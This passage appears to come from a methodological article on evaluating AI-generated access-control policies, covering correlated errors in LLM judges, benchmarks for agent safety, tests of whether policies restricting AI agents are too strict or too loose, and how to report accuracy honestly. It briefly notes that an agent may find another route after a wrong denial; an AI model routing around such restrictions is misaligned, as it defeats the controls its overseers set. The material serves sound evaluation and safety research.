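where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Here ρ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Kohli also tried Dawid–Skene, a standard latent class method for combining annotators. Neither it nor weighting the judges by accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent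 judges would have achieved.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but together they provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

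A latent class model is therefore most useful when its sources draw on different information, such as the written guidelines, interviews with ward staff and a record of complaints about access. If the sources all draw on the same document, the clinic would do better to use the bounds given earlier to report the range of true error consistent with its data.

### Evidence that does not need a reference policy

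A researcher can also test a generated policy against what the owners care about without writing a complete reference. The researcher can check whether the policy has required properties, what work it lets people do, and what harm it prevents.

A required property is a rule that every acceptable policy must obey, such as "nobody may read a record after leaving the clinic's employment". A solver can check the rule against every request at once. Few studies of AI agents state requirements precisely enough for this. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. It found that 61% stated no requirements and another 24% gave only general goals, such as telling an agent to refuse anything "unsafe" without defining the word. A program can check a more precise requirement, such as a rule against changing a booking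 once the passenger has flown part of the trip. Hong and colleagues judged that conventional software checks could enforce 74% of the requirements in three benchmarks that did state them.

This evidence assumes that the properties are right and that the list covers what matters. The property "Only the care team may read a patient's record" would wrongly exclude the clinic's covering staff, even though it sounds sensible. If the list contains only prohibitions, a policy that denies everything satisfies it.

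Task completion can expose a policy that is too strict. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a new policy for each task a user gives an AI agent. On a benchmark of 97 short tasks, agents working under these policies completed between one and five fewer tasks than agents with no policy, depending on the model. A comparison like this assumes that the tasks represent the legitimate work people need to do and that the benchmark recognises success correctly. It can't detect a policy that is too loose, because an agent that may do anything will complete the most tasks. An agent may also find another route after a wrong denial, so a completed task doesn't show that every denial was right.

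To measure how loose the policies were, Tiffany and colleagues listed harmful outcomes that each policy ought to make impossible. They assumed that the agent might attempt anything the policy allowed, then looked for a permitted series of actions that would cause each outcome. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of the listed outcomes on the short tasks, and 62% to 85% on a benchmark of longer ones.

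Both tests are needed, because judging by completion alone would have favoured the looser policies. On the short tasks, a simple list of permitted tools reduced the number of completed tasks by at most two, a slightly smaller loss than under Sapien's policies, but it ruled out only 83% to 87% of the harmful outcomes.

Ruling out known harms assumes that someone has listed the harms that matter and that failing to find a harmful route means none exists. It also doesn't fully settle the question of intent. Tiffany and colleagues note that their system takes the user's request as given. If the user names the wrong file to delete, the policy will allow the deletion, and a vague request will produce a loose policy.

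A policy can pass all these tests and still be wrong about a request they don't include, such as one from a covering nurse.

### What to report

A reader can judge a score only if the study states where its reference came from and how anyone checked it.

| What to state | Details | In the 400-task example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Who wrote the reference, from what material and for what purpose, and whether they had seen the model's output | The authors and their sources |
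| Audit | How the researchers chose cases, how many they checked, and what the auditor could see and whom they could consult | 60 of 280 matches and 60 of 120 disagreements, at random |
| Open cases | How many there were, and whether the study clarified them, accepted several answers, reported them separately or excluded them | The number of open tasks and the rule for scoring them |
| Scores | Agreement on all cases, results for each audited group, and the corrected estimate with its interval | 70% agreement; 95% and 40% right; estimate 78.5% (74.1% to 82.9%) |
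| Version | The exact release of the reference and any corrections to it | The release number and date |

The version matters because maintainers repair references, as Sierra did with its airline tasks.

Scarinci and colleagues are unusually careful about describing their audit. No one reviewed about 86% of their labels, so they avoid calling the whole data set human-validated and instead describe labels as expert-adjudicated, automatically accepted or independently audited. They also disclose that the expert was unsure about six of the 400 audited labels. They counted these six as correct, but report that the share of overturned labels would rise from 3.0% to 4.5% if all six were wrong.

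A study that has only compared policies with a reference should report "70% agreement" rather than "70% accuracy". Similarly, Obradović notes that "apparent" sensitivity and specificity are also called positive and negative agreement, which are the safer terms when the reference is imperfect. Obradović adds that FDA guidance requires studies of diagnostic tests to report confidence intervals with their results. Policy studies could usefully do the same.

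### Rewriting a claim

Suppose the researchers in the example had reviewed only the disagreements and written the first claim below. Each later version fixes the problem in the one before it.

1. **"The model writes correct access policies 82% of the time."** This counts every match with the reference as correct, although the audit found that about 5% of the matches are wrong.
2. **"The model writes correct access policies 78.5% of the time."** The number is now the best estimate, but it comes from only 120 checks and the claim gives no margin of error.
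3. **"The model writes correct access policies an estimated 78.5% of the time (95% interval: 74% to 83%)."** The interval applies to the benchmark, while the sentence is about access policies in general.
4. **"On the 400 tasks in version 1.1 of the benchmark, the model wrote a correct policy an estimated 78.5% of the time (95% interval: 74% to 83%)."** A reader still can't tell who decided what "correct" means, or how the estimate relates to the benchmark's own score.
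5. **"On the 400 tasks in version 1.1 of the benchmark, 70% of the model's policies were equivalent to the reference. An auditor who consulted the policies' owners checked random samples of the matches and the disagreements, 120 tasks in all. From those judgements, we estimate that 78.5% of the model's policies do what the owners want (95% interval: 74% to 83%)."**

The evidence supports the fifth version, as long as the study also reports how the auditor treated open cases. It doesn't show how well the model would handle the clinic's own guidelines. To find that out, the clinic would have to run the model on them and have the head of records check a random sample of the resulting decisions.
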